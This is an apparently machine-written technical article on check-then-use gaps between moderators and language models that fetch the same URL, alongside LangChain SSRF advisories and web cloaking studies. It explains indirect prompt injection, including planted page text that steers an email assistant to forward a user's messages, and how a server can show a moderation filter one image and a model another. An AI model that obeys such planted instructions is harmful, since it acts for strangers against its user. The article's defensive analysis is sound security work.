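# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps when moderators and models fetch the same remote content

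## How a page can change between a safety check and its use

Time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) is a security flaw in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if the check still held. Researchers first described it in the 1970s, in operating systems. It now also occurs in systems built around language models, because a system may check web content before a model reads it and then let the model fetch that content again. A fetcher is a program that requests the content at a web address. A moderator is anything that judges remote content before a model may use it, whether a classifier, a filter, a scanner, or a human reviewer.

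A web address tells a client where to request content, and whoever runs the server there decides what to send back each time. A weather page, for example, keeps the same address but is meant to change every day. A moderator that approves an address has judged only the text it received on one occasion, and a model that fetches the same address later may receive something else.

### The file example

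The standard account of the flaw concerns files, not web pages. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, traced it to two early studies of operating system security, the RISOS project of 1976 and the Protection Analysis project of 1978, both of which filed it under errors of timing. (Older papers spell the abbreviation TOCTTOU.)

The main example of this gap is a Unix program that runs with administrator privileges on behalf of an ordinary user. The program must save data to a file only if that user has permission to write to it. It first checks whether the user may write to the file at some path, say /tmp/X. If so, it opens /tmp/X and writes. Between the check and the opening, somebody can replace /tmp/X with a link to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file instead of the file it checked. Because the program has administrator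 privileges, the operating system allows the write, and an ordinary user can alter the password file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in their session-logging code.

Each step is correct on its own, but the sequence relies on the assumption that a name still refers to the same thing the second time. Unix programs can refer to a file by path name or by file descriptor. The system follows a path name from the beginning every time a program uses it. A file descriptor is a reference that the system gives a program when it opens a file, and it leads to that file whatever happens to the name afterwards. Bishop and Dilger concluded from this that the flaw is possible if the check and the use both go by path name. It is also possible if one goes by path name and the other by descriptor, unless the first step is the one that turned the name into that descriptor.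 If both go by descriptor, switching the name has no effect.

Bishop and Dilger set two conditions for a possible gap between check and use to be exploitable. The programming condition is that an interval exists between two steps, the second of which relies on the first. The environmental condition is that an attacker can change what the name refers to during that interval. A file in a directory that only trusted users can alter fails the second condition, so the program is safe there even though its code meets the first. They also showed that a path can be trusted only if every part of it can, because anyone who can redirect one directory along the way can redirect the whole path.

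They tried the analysis on sendmail, a mail server. Their tool flagged 24 possible intervals, and reading the code by hand showed that five were real. One of the five let an attacker loosen the permissions on somebody else's file. The next release, sendmail 8.7, fixed this by changing permissions through the file's descriptor instead of its name. They also proved, from a general theorem about what programs can decide about other programs, that no tool can find every such flaw in every program. They did not test whether their method would work for objects on a network, and left that question to future work.

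On the web, the environmental condition is usually met. The person who wants to slip something past a moderator often runs the server, and can change the page at will without breaking into anything.

The flaw now has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE-367* defines it as a check on a resource whose state can change before use "in a way that invalidates the results of the check". A web address also fits well with the description in a related entry, MITRE's *CWE-386*, which covers programs that rely on a constant reference even though it can lead to a different object over time.

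Vulnerabilities of this type are still being found. The vulnerability database behind GCVE's *CWE-367* page listed 1,408 of them by October 2026, and one case from that year involved models downloaded from a remote repository. Diffusers, a software library for running image-generating diffusion models, downloads models from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository. It refuses to run custom code that comes with a model unless the user has allowed it. The library based that decision on one download, then loaded the model from a second download under the same name. A change to the repository between the two downloads could therefore bring in code that had never been checked. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaw. Users who had pinned a revision, choosing in advance the exact version to download, were not exposed because both downloads returned the same content.

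### Two remedies, and how far they reach on the web

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main ways systems programmers address this flaw, then applies the idea to AI agents that operate a web browser. The first is to bind early, which means turning the name into a stable reference once and using that reference for everything afterwards. The sendmail fix does this. The second is to combine the check and the use into a single indivisible, or "atomic", operation, so that nothing can change between them.

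A weaker measure is to shorten the time between the check and the use. MITRE lists this among its mitigations but warns that it "will not fix the problem", though it may make an attack harder. Locking the resource does help, provided the program takes the lock before the check. MITRE's most basic advice is not to check before use at all. That leaves the resource as untrustworthy as before, but nobody is falsely reassured by a check that may no longer hold.

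Little of this transfers directly to web addresses. A client cannot lock someone else's server, and it has no handle, like a file descriptor, that forces the server to return the same bytes next time. The closest equivalent is a snapshot, a stored copy of the fetched content that no longer depends on the original server.

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other fetchers use to request pages, has one operation that joins a check to a use. Under the current standard, whose text appears in Varnish's *rfc9110*, a client can add an If-Match header to a request, with a tag identifying the version it saw earlier. The server compares this tag with that of its current version and must not carry out the request if they differ. The header is well suited to its main purpose, which is to stop two people who edit the same resource from overwriting each other's work. As a safety check, it protects against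 accidental changes, but because the server does the comparing, it can't stop an operator from deliberately showing the moderator one thing and the model another.

Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers give an outside program no standard way to freeze a changing page while the program evaluates it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe the same problem in AI agents more generally. An agent makes a series of separate tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then sending an invitation, and the world can change between one call and the next.

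### A notation for what the checker and the model receive

The file example has one source of error, the passage of time. Web addresses have a second, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Write

c(u, t, f)

for the content that address u returns at time t to fetcher f. The letter f stands for everything about the request that the server can observe and act on. The idea has a precedent in Booth (2011), a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, which treats a web resource as a function of two things, the time and the request.

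The check sees c(u, t₁, f₁). The model sees c(u, t₂, f₂). The result of the check carries over to the model's copy if the two are equal:

c(u, t₁, f₁) = c(u, t₂, f₂)

Both the time and the fetcher differ between the two sides. To separate their effects, consider a third quantity, c(u, t₂, f₁), which is what the moderator would have received if it had fetched at the moment when the model did. The comparison then splits in two:

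- **Time gap:** c(u, t₁, f₁) ≠ c(u, t₂, f₁). The same fetcher receives different content at different moments.
- **Fetcher gap:** c(u, t₂, f₁) ≠ c(u, t₂, f₂). Different fetchers receive different content at the same moment.

If the checked content differs from the used content, at least one of the two inequalities holds, and both may.

A scanner might fetch a shop's product page at 9:00 and a model might fetch it at 9:05. If the shop raises the price for everyone at 9:03, the difference between the two copies is a time gap. The copies can also differ because the scanner and the model connect from different countries, so the shop quotes euros to one and dollars to the other. This is a fetcher gap, and it would occur even if both fetched the page at 9:00.

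If the delay t₂ − t₁ shrinks to zero, both sides of the time gap become c(u, t₁, f₁) and the gap closes. The fetcher gap becomes a comparison of c(u, t₁, f₁) with c(u, t₁, f₂), which can differ as much as before because the comparison does not depend on the delay. Shortening the attack window, the interval between check and use in which a change does harm, is therefore a partial defence against the time gap but no defence against the fetcher gap. Repeated checking has the same limit, because a moderator that returns to an address every minute still sees only what f₁ receives.

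Conversely, if the moderator and model look identical to the server, the fetcher gap closes, but the time gap remains as long as they fetch at different times. Only a single fetch, with both reading the result, makes both t and f equal.

HTTP is designed to let servers send different versions of a page to different fetchers. Servers routinely choose a language or compression format to suit the client, and the Vary response header lists which parts of the request may have influenced the choice. An asterisk in that header means that something else may have played a role, possibly the client's network address. A missing Vary header is no evidence that everyone receives the same page, because the standard in Varnish's copy allows a server to omit the header when the operator cares more about efficient caching. A server that varies its content by region therefore need not declare it. Varying content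 to deceive some visitors is called cloaking, and an operator who does this has no reason to disclose it in a header.

### Same bytes, different text

Suppose that both gaps are closed, and moderator and model hold exactly the same bytes, b. Neither of them works on raw bytes. Each has some procedure that extracts text from them, r₁ for the moderator and r₂ for the model, and the procedures may disagree:

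- **Reading gap:** r₁(b) ≠ r₂(b). The bytes are equal and the extracted text is not.

This flaw, too, is older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-436* (2006) calls it an "interpretation conflict", in which one product acts wrongly because another handles the same input differently. It is common in proxies, firewalls and anti-virus software, which must predict how the machine behind them will treat what they let through. The entry's first example is network intrusion detection. Operating systems differed widely in how they handled unusual packets, so a detection system could not reliably predict how the receiving computer would interpret them. A second example involves the null character, which marks the end of a piece of text in C but is an ordinary character in Perl. If a Perl program checks a string containing a null character and passes it to a C function, the function may read only part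 of what Perl checked.

Two copies are usually confirmed to be identical by comparing their digests, which are short cryptographic fingerprints computed from the bytes. Equal digests rule out a time gap or a fetcher gap between the copies, but not a reading gap, in which the moderator and the model interpret the same bytes differently.

### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an unchecked page can control what a model does as well as make its answers inaccurate. The paper introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions placed in content that a model is likely to retrieve, and which the model may then follow as if its user had given them. Until then, researchers had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between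 data and instructions, since a retrieved page and a user's request both reach the model as text. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built for the purpose. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user could not see them.

Some of the harms they describe affect what the chatbot tells the user, such as a false summary or an omitted source. But planted instructions could also determine whether and how a model calls other software. An assistant that reads and sends email might follow a stranger's instructions to search the user's messages and send on what it found, with no human involved at any point. A short instruction on one page could also lead the model to fetch more instructions from a second address, which a check on the first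 page would not have covered. Much like the Unix program with the administrator's privileges, the model holds permissions that the page's author lacks, and it may use them because of text that no moderator has seen.

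## Image addresses fetched separately by a filter and a model

Some applications let a user supply a picture by pasting its web address. Suppose the developer of one wants to keep violent pictures from the model. The application sends the address to a moderation service, which downloads the picture, classifies it and returns a pass. The application then sends the same address to the company that runs the model, which downloads the picture again. In the notation above, the moderation service classified c(u, t₁, f₁) and the model receives c(u, t₂, f₂). The application never held either copy, so it cannot compare them.

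### Which interfaces accept an address

Whether this can happen depends on what the two interfaces accept. OpenAI's *Create moderation*, the reference page for its moderation endpoint, gives an example request with an image in a field called "url". That field can hold either a web address or the image itself, encoded as base64 text. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision*, developers can send an image to a model in either of these forms or give the ID of a file they uploaded earlier. The field's name therefore doesn't show whether anything will be downloaded. If a developer copies a web address from the moderation request into the model request, the code will look as if it passes one image to both.

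OpenAI's guide does not state which machine downloads the image, but one of its examples is a command-line request containing only a question and an address, so the download must happen after the request reaches OpenAI. Anthropic's *Vision* has a similar example for Claude. Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accept a public address, base64 data or an uploaded file. Google does state that the Gemini API fetches an external address itself while processing a request, and fetches it again for each new request. That option was fairly new in January 2026, when a developer's blog post, *Simplifying Multimodal Inputs*, used it to replace a complicated helper function with two lines of code.

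Moderation services vary more in how they accept images. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a filter that rates how likely an image is to contain adult, violent or other sensitive material. The filter accepts a web address, a path in Google's storage service, or the image's bytes. According to Microsoft's *Image Operations*, Azure AI Content Safety accepts either the bytes or an address in Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's storage service, and refuses a request that contains both. Microsoft's quickstart guide marks sending the bytes as "recommended". Amazon Rekognition accepts bytes or a reference to an object in Amazon's S3 storage, according to AWS's *Image*, but not arbitrary web addresses. AWS documents the same two options for Rekognition's moderation operation.

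| Interface | Role | Arbitrary web address | Bytes in the request | Stored file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Check | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | Check | Yes | Yes | Cloud Storage path |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | Check | No | Yes | Blob Storage address |
| AWS Rekognition | Check | No | Yes | S3 object |
| OpenAI models | Use | Yes | Yes | Uploaded file |
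| Google Gemini API | Use | Yes | Yes | Uploaded file or registered Cloud Storage file |
| Anthropic Claude API | Use | Yes | Yes | Uploaded file |
| Anthropic Claude on Amazon Bedrock, or on Google Cloud under Google's management | Use | No | Yes | No |
| Meta model API | Use | Yes | Yes | Uploaded file |

Failed requests provide older and more direct evidence that Google itself fetches the images its filter checks. In a 2018 support thread, *Can't use images from our site on vision api for annotation*, a developer complained that SafeSearch could not load pictures from their company's image host, although it loaded the same picture from another site. The error message told the developer to download the content and pass it in. A reply from April 2019, in a thread that Lightrun reposted, explained that a host may deny Google's request, or that Google may limit its own requests to a host.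 It advised against depending on externally hosted images in production. The concern was reliability, but a host that serves other visitors and refuses Google already creates a fetcher gap. Sending the bytes, as Google advised, also helps when a host is deliberately deceptive.

Intermediaries can add another fetch. CometAPI, which resells access to other companies' models, has a moderation endpoint modelled on OpenAI's and requires that its own servers be able to download the image at any address submitted. If a developer moderates an image through CometAPI and then sends the address directly to the model provider, both companies fetch the picture.

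### Where the two copies can differ

If both requests carry the image's address, the image can change between the two fetches, or the server can send different images to the filter and the model. Using one company for both steps does not guarantee that they use the same image. OpenAI, for instance, documents its moderation endpoint and its models as separate requests and does not promise that the model request reuses the image downloaded for moderation.

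An application cannot use the moderation result to tell whether the model later received the same image. OpenAI's endpoint returns an ID, the name of the moderation model and the scores. SafeSearch returns a likelihood for each of five categories, and Azure returns a severity level for each of four. None of these responses includes a digest of the image the service checked.

A filter and a model can still receive different images when only one of them accepts web addresses. Rekognition does not accept them, so an application must download a web image before having it checked. If the application then gives the model the original address, the model provider downloads the image again, and this copy may differ from the one Rekognition checked. The reverse can happen with Claude on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models. Claude accepts only base64 images there, so it reads exactly what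 the application sends, but if the application gave the filter an address, the filter checked a separate download.

Both gaps close if the application downloads the picture once and sends the same bytes in both requests, since neither provider then contacts the host. However, the services have different size limits. OpenAI accepts files of up to 20 MB for moderation, Azure's filter accepts up to 4 MB and 2,048 pixels a side, and Rekognition accepts up to 5 MB. Claude's interface accepts images of up to 8,000 pixels a side. If an application shrinks a picture to fit the filter but sends the original to the model, the model receives an image the filter didn't check, even if the host never changes the picture. The application should shrink the picture first and send the smaller version to both.

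Some stored files are fixed copies, while others are only names for content that can change. When a developer uploads a file to the Gemini API, Google keeps that copy for 48 hours and the model reads it on each request. Developers can also register a file already in Google Cloud Storage, which can give the API access for up to 30 days. The API still fetches a registered file anew for each request, and Google does not describe registration as fixing a version, so anyone who can overwrite the file may be able to change what the model reads after a check. Often only the developer can overwrite it, but if the application keeps images where its users can replace them, this meets Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition that an attacker can change what the name refers to.

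In AWS's *detect_moderation_labels*, the reference to an image in Amazon S3 storage has a field for the version as well as the name, so a check can specify one stored version of a picture instead of whatever now has that name. If the application later reads the same version and sends it to the model, the check still applies, because the version number identifies the checked picture as a file descriptor identified the checked file for sendmail.

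Anthropic explains that every request to Claude resends the full conversation history, including its images. Base64 images are resent as the same bytes, but for images given by address, only the address is resent, and Anthropic does not state in the guide whether it downloads the image again. Google fetches external addresses for each request, so a check made before the first turn would have to remain valid for every later request that includes the address.

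OpenAI also lets a developer use a single request to get the model's answer and moderation scores for both the input and the output. OpenAI does not state whether the moderation model and the main model read the same downloaded copy of an image, so an outsider can't tell whether this closes the gap or only moves it inside the company. The main model still reads the input and answers as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to check the scores before they show the answer to a user or act on it. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after all of it is available. If moderation fails, the developer gets an error instead of scores.

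The Gemini API includes what Google's guide calls "a content moderation check on the URL", and an address that fails gets a status marking it unsafe. Google does not specify in the guide whether the check looks up the address itself, for example in a list of known bad sites, or examines the content the address returns. If it examines the content, it is also unclear whether it uses the same download that the model reads.

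Neither these guides nor the two LangChain advisories below describe an incident in which somebody used one address to serve a harmless image to a filter and a different image to a model. This exact gap is an inference from how the interfaces work. The inference is fairly safe where Google states that it fetches per request, but it does not show how often anyone exploits the gap.

### An unchecked image download in LangChain

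The closest documented case involves downloading an image from its address to estimate token use rather than to filter it. LangChain, a framework for building agents and other applications on language models, has a function that estimates how many tokens, the units in which providers measure and bill input, a set of messages will use. For an image, the estimate depends on width and height. Several of OpenAI's models divide a picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which a model-specific multiplier converts into billed tokens. The dimensions can't be determined from the address alone, so LangChain downloaded the picture to measure it, except where the developer had asked for low detail.

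An application with a filter can thus have three fetchers for one image address: the filter, the token counter and the model provider. Only the token counter runs on the application's own server, inside the developer's network.

In February 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-2G6R-C272-W58R* (2026) disclosed that the token counter downloaded the image at any address it received without validating the address. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-26013, is a case of server-side request forgery (SSRF), which PointGuard AI's *LangChain Image Fetch Flaw Enables SSRF Risk (CVE-2026-26013)* defines as an application fetching an address from a user without validating or restricting its destination. This is dangerous because the request comes from the company's server, which can often reach machines on the company's private network that outside users usually can't. The server may also be able to reach the cloud provider's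 metadata service, from which a cloud machine reads information about itself, sometimes including credentials. The token counter could run during logging or budgeting, so the download did not require a call to a model.

The practical harm was small. The attacker never received the response, the library raised an error when it tried to parse anything other than an image, and a five-second timeout limited the load on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives a severity of 3.7 out of 10. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, scored it 7.8 on its own scale and warned of possible credential theft. The lower score is more convincing, because an attacker who never sees a response can't read a credential in it. PointGuard AI knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation at the time of disclosure.

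LangChain's developers fixed the flaw by checking the address before the download and rejecting private network addresses, cloud metadata services and invalid types of address. They also capped downloads at 50 MB, made the five-second timeout explicit and let developers turn image downloads off. The fix needed two packages, version 1.1.9 of langchain-openai and version 1.2.11 of langchain-core. NVD's *CVE-2026-26013 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, lists only the langchain-core version. The code that downloads images is in langchain-openai, so a developer who followed that record and updated only langchain-core would have left the download code unchanged.

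### Two lookups of the same host name

The new check had its own time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An image address contains a host name, such as example.com, which a computer must turn into a numeric network address before it can connect. The computer gets that numeric address from the Domain Name System (DNS), and whoever controls the host name decides which address DNS returns. LangChain's check looked up the name and made sure that the result was not a private address. The code then passed the original web address to a separate download function, which looked up the name again and connected to whatever address came back.

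GitHub's *GHSA-R7W7-9XR2-QQ2R* (2026) disclosed this in April as CVE-2026-41488. Through DNS rebinding, an attacker's host name could lead to a public machine during the check and to a private machine, or the application's own server, during the download. The check and the download looked up the host name separately, and nothing ensured that they got the same network address. The Unix program in the file example had the same problem because it looked up a path name twice.

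GitHub's advisory describes the flaw as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) window but lists it only under CWE-918, the category for server-side request forgery. A count of vulnerabilities listed under CWE-367, the TOCTOU category, would therefore miss it.

The severity was again low, at 3.1 out of 10 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026). The token counter passed the downloaded data straight to Pillow, an image-processing library, to get the image's dimensions, and never returned or logged the data. An attacker therefore could not use it to extract information from an internal service, but could still probe blindly, inferring from delays or errors whether an internal machine accepts connections. The score is lower than February's because it is based on the assumption that someone other than the attacker must act for the attack to work. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026), the official record,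 listed exploitation as "none" on 27 April.

Version 1.1.14 of langchain-openai replaced the check and the separate download with a single component that does both. It looks up the host name once and tests every network address returned, since there can be several. It then pins the connection to an address that passed, so it can download the image without a second lookup. It also refuses to follow redirects, which could send the download to a destination that was never checked.

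In February, GitHub had suggested two workarounds for developers who could not upgrade at once, and the April flaw shows that the second is stronger. The first was to validate image addresses before passing them to the token counter or the model. A developer who does this by looking up the host name repeats LangChain's mistake, because the later download will look up the name again. The second was to block connections from the server to private network addresses. This works no matter how many lookups came before, because it acts on the connection itself. It should also have stopped most rebinding attacks on the token counter, although a connection from the server to itself may never pass through a network filter.

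### A check on the destination and a check on the content

Both LangChain fixes dealt with which machine the server would contact, not which picture that machine would send. A public image host passes the destination check every time, and it can still send a photograph of a cat to the token counter and a violent picture to the model. April's fix ensures that LangChain contacts the machine it approved, but not that the model sees the picture LangChain measured. If the two pictures differ in size, the token estimate will also be wrong.

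Even if a moderation service downloads a picture and finds it harmless, the developer can't be sure where the application's own server will connect if it downloads from the same address later. The moderation service made its request from its own network with its own DNS lookup, and the application's server will make a separate one.

A destination check is valid only for one connection, so the program has to download over that connection, as LangChain now does. Pinning a network address doesn't ensure that the content stays the same. A content check is valid only for the bytes it covered, so the model has to read those same bytes. The pin also no longer applies if the application validates a web address and then passes it to OpenAI or Google. The provider does its own lookup and opens its own connection, so it has to protect its own network.

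Developers can close the content gap by downloading each picture once and sending the bytes to both services. Their own server, rather than the providers, then requests a user-chosen address from inside their network. Unless the server ties a destination check to the connection itself, this change would reintroduce the flaw that LangChain fixed in February.

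## Web cloaking against search engines, ad reviewers and phishing scanners

Website operators exploited the fetcher gap long before anyone connected a language model to the web. A search engine ranks a page by the copy its crawler, an automated fetcher, downloaded, but people who click on the result fetch the page again. Some operators send the crawler a page that ranks well and send people something else. By 2006, researchers were already publishing ways to detect this.

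Unlike the ordinary variation described earlier, cloaking is meant to deceive, by winning approval for a page that ordinary visitors will never receive. In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues consider it harmless for a site to adapt its pages to small screens, to the visitor's language or region, or to individual users.

Cloaking is useful wherever a reviewer's verdict on a page decides how many people reach it. Sellers of counterfeit goods, medicines and diet supplements use it to get free visitors from search engines. Advertisers use it to get past the reviewers who enforce an advertising network's rules. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) gives the example of an advertisement for essay writing that led people to a plagiarism service, which Google's rules forbid but its checks missed. The network can also lose money over the advertisements it accepts.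 Google paid $500 million to settle a case over advertisements from unlicensed pharmacies. People who plant malware on websites also use cloaking, so that the attack reaches vulnerable browsers but not security scanners. The same method works against other automated visitors, including AI agents.

### Cloaking software for sale

Operators can buy cloaking software ready-made. Invernizzi and colleagues searched underground forums and obtained the ten packages that members discussed most. Prices ranged from $167 to $13,188. The simplest packages were WordPress add-ons, while others included a modified web server. The packages classified visitors by their network, their browser and the circumstances of the visit.

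Four of the packages came with a list of network addresses to treat as reviewers. Three of these lists came from the same subscription service, which charged $350 a year and updated its list twice a day. That service's list contained 54,166 addresses, mostly belonging to search engines. The fourth list covered 51.7 million addresses at 122 organisations, including 30 security companies along with hosting providers and universities. A crawler on a listed network gets the harmless page no matter how closely its browser imitates a person's.

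The packages had converged on similar checks, and Invernizzi and colleagues saw no reason for the sellers to add subtler ones while these still worked. But the lists were incomplete, and the subscription service never identified the researchers' addresses when they visited sites that relied on it.

### Comparing what different visitors receive

One way to look for a fetcher gap is to fetch an address as several visitors and compare the copies c(u, t, f₁), c(u, t, f₂), c(u, t, f₃) and so on. Invernizzi and colleagues built a system that did this with 11 browsing profiles. Some identified themselves as Google's crawler and connected from Google's network. Others posed as people using Chrome on a computer or an Android phone, and connected through a cloud provider, a home or a mobile carrier. Each profile fetched every address three times, for a total of 33 fetches per address and more than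 7 million in the whole study.

The system compared the copies in several ways. For the text and the page's code, it used a hash that turns similar documents into similar strings of 64 bits, so the number of bits that differ indicates how far apart two copies are. (A digest would be useless here, because changing a single character produces a completely different digest.) For rendering, it counted the pixels that differed between two screenshots. For most of the rest it listed the items in each copy, A and B, and computed

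difference = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the share of all the items that the two copies do not have in common. If one copy has ten images, the other has eight, and six appear in both, there are 12 different images in total and the difference is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. The system applied this formula to the images, to the elements that make up the page's structure, and to the network requests that the page triggered, which reveal redirects. It also applied it to topics. One program extracted up to ten topics from the text and another up to ten from the screenshot, so that a page could change its wording without raising an alarm as long as it stayed on the same subject.

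Each profile fetched every address three times to measure how much a page varies when the visitor stays the same. The system then divided the difference between profiles by this ordinary variation, because a difference of 0.5 may be normal for one site and suspicious for another. A news site that differs by 0.5 between profiles and by 0.4 between two fetches from one profile has a ratio of 1.25. A shop that differs by 0.5 between profiles but only 0.05 between fetches from one profile has a ratio of 10.

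A classifier built from many decision trees learned which combinations of these measurements indicated cloaking. The researchers trained and tested it on 94,946 labelled addresses, of which 75,079 came from a list of popular websites they presumed honest and 19,867 from a collection of counterfeit shops known to cloak against Google's crawler. No single measurement was enough, since even the most informative sign, a script sending the visitor to another site, occurred at only 41.8% of the cloaked addresses, against 0.62% of the others. A method that grouped the addresses without labelled examples did much worse than the classifier, wrongly flagging 9.7% of the honest ones.

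The trained classifier was right about 95.5% of the addresses and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest ones. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every address honest would have scored 79% on this set. The classifier caught 82.0% of the addresses labelled as cloaked. Some of those it missed were probably not cloaking when they were crawled, since many of the counterfeit shops turned out not to cloak and others had closed by the time the crawlers arrived.

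Some false alarms arose because a site had revised its page between one profile's fetch and another's. The researchers had set no deadline for completing all the fetches of an address, so the classifier mistook changes over time for differences in what the site served each profile. Other false alarms came from failed connections and from a protection service that showed some of the crawlers a waiting page. A few apparent false alarms were correct, because popular sites were carrying cloaked advertisements, probably without their operators' knowledge.

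Invernizzi and colleagues then ran the classifier on 135,577 unlabelled addresses from Google. It flagged 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury brands, and 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. If the error rates from the labelled set carry over, false alarms make up at most 0.9 percentage points of each figure, so at least nine in ten of the flagged search results and eight in ten of the flagged advertisements were cloaked. The researchers chose these search terms because scammers favour them, so the figures are a poor guide to the web as a whole. They also did not track whether Google later removed the pages.

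### How many alarms are right

Most moderators scan pages that are far less likely to cloak. Take 1,000,000 pages of which 1 in 1,000 cloaks, which makes 1,000 cloaked pages and 999,000 honest ones. The classifier wrongly flags 0.9% of the honest pages:

0.009 × 999,000 = 8,991 false alarms

Even if it caught every cloaked page, only 1,000 of the 9,991 alarms, about 10%, would be right. At the measured detection rate of 82.0% it would catch 820 cloaked pages, and about 8% of the alarms would be right. The share climbs steeply as cloaking becomes more common:

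| Cloaked pages per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 820 | 8,991 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 8,200 | 8,910 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 82,000 | 8,100 | 91% |

The luxury-brand searches resemble the bottom row. Ordinary browsing is closer to the top row, judging by measurements from Duan, Wang and Lee. They found cloaking in 0.36% of the results and 0.07% of the advertisements that Google returned for popular search terms. For terms prone to abuse, such as those about gambling or medicines, the figures were 2% and 0.32%. These are probably underestimates, because their crawler claimed to be Google's but did not connect from Google's network, so it would have missed cloaking on sites that check a visitor's network.

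A moderator that ran this classifier over ordinary web traffic and blocked every flagged page would therefore block far more honest pages than cloaked ones. Comparison works better for links that someone already has reason to suspect, or for choosing which pages to check more slowly and carefully.

### Moving the comparison into the user's browser

Invernizzi and colleagues predicted that cloakers would target their visitors more narrowly as detection improved, and advised anyone running a system like theirs to test regularly whether its set of profiles was still sufficient. Narrower targeting makes the cloaker lose some genuine customers along with the reviewers, but it also means the defender has to imitate more and more kinds of visitor.

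To avoid this, they proposed running the check in real visitors' browsers instead of imitating visitors. A search engine would attach a compact summary of its crawler's copy to each result. When somebody clicked a result, their browser would compare the page it received with the summary and warn them of a large difference. This tests the original condition directly by comparing the copy the reviewer checked, c(u, t₁, f₁), with the copy the user received, c(u, t₂, f₂), so the reviewer no longer has to guess what f₂ looks like to the server.

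The time gap can still make the browser warn about an honest page, since a summary of a news site's front page may be out of date within the hour. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested a variant in which the browser sends its own summary to the search engine, which fetches the page again before deciding. This variant would have to protect private content and guard against people who send false reports to get a competitor's page removed.

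Duan, Wang and Lee built a system that takes the first of these approaches. Their server fetches a page repeatedly as a crawler and models how much it normally changes. An extension in the user's browser downloads the model and compares it with the user's copy of the page, which never leaves the computer. The system detected 97.1% of cloaked pages with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and added a delay of about a tenth of a second. In the example above, these rates would give 971 true alarms and 2,997 false ones, so about a quarter of alarms would be right. The real share should be higher, because they measured the 0.3% after leaving out pages that were identical for crawler and user. However, when a user visits an address the server has never crawled, the extension has nothing to compare the page with.

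*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) proposes having a language model analyse the page in the user's browser, which avoids sending the address or content to an outside service.

### Phishing scanners

Phishing sites imitate the login page of a bank or another service to steal passwords and payment details. Many are set up with phishing kits, which are packages of ready-made pages and code, and much of that code is meant to turn scanners away. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that 46.1% blocked visitors from listed network addresses, most of which belonged to cloud and security companies. Another 21.8% had no means of evasion. Code reuse was common, and 126 kits contained the same set of evasion files.

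*PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites a higher figure from Penghui Zhang and colleagues (2022), who found some form of cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 kits. The difference may come from which kits each team could collect and what it counted as evasion. On either count, many phishing sites are likely to turn away a scanner that visits from a data centre.

The survey *From Past to Present* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of cloaking and reports that many studies have found anti-phishing systems vulnerable to both. In server-side cloaking, the server selects which page to send, which creates a fetcher gap. In client-side cloaking, a script in the page selects what to display after the page arrives. If the script already contains everything it needs, this creates a reading gap, in which the scanner and the victim receive identical bytes but see different pages.

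PhishParrot is a system designed to identify which kind of visitor would receive the phishing page at each suspicious address. It first makes a plain visit and records details of the domain, the network traffic and the page. It then searches a database of earlier visits for similar cases and selects five in which a crawler reached the phishing page and five in which it did not. A language model uses these examples to propose a browser configuration, country and network type. PhishParrot visits the address again with those settings and passes the resulting page to a separate phishing detector.

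Nakano and colleagues tested it on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025. They compared it with a fixed scanner in a United States cloud data centre and with a crawler that took on a random user profile for each visit. They passed the pages from all three to the same detectors: ChatPhishDetector, which uses a language model; VisualPhishnet, which compares screenshots; and StackModel, which examines the address and the page's code.

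| Detector | Accuracy with fixed scanner | Accuracy with random user profile | Accuracy with PhishParrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | 58.9% | 64.4% | 92.7% |
| VisualPhishnet | 50.8% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| StackModel | 54.6% | 54.4% | 86.7% |

About 53% of the addresses were not phishing, so a detector that called everything harmless would have done about as well as most of the detectors in the first two columns. Imitating a random user brought little improvement. PhishParrot chose 91 different profiles, which suggests that a scanner with one fixed profile, however convincing, would miss sites aimed at other kinds of users.

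Defeating cloaking cannot explain all of the gain. With ChatPhishDetector, the share of phishing sites detected rose from 61.9% to 95.0%, as one would expect if the scanner had begun to receive the real pages. But the share of harmless sites correctly cleared also rose, from 52.4% to 89.6%, and the operators of harmless sites have no reason to cloak. The labels may be part of the explanation. Nakano and colleagues counted an address as phishing if at least five of the roughly 90 security engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged it as malicious, and cloaking can hide phishing pages from those engines too.

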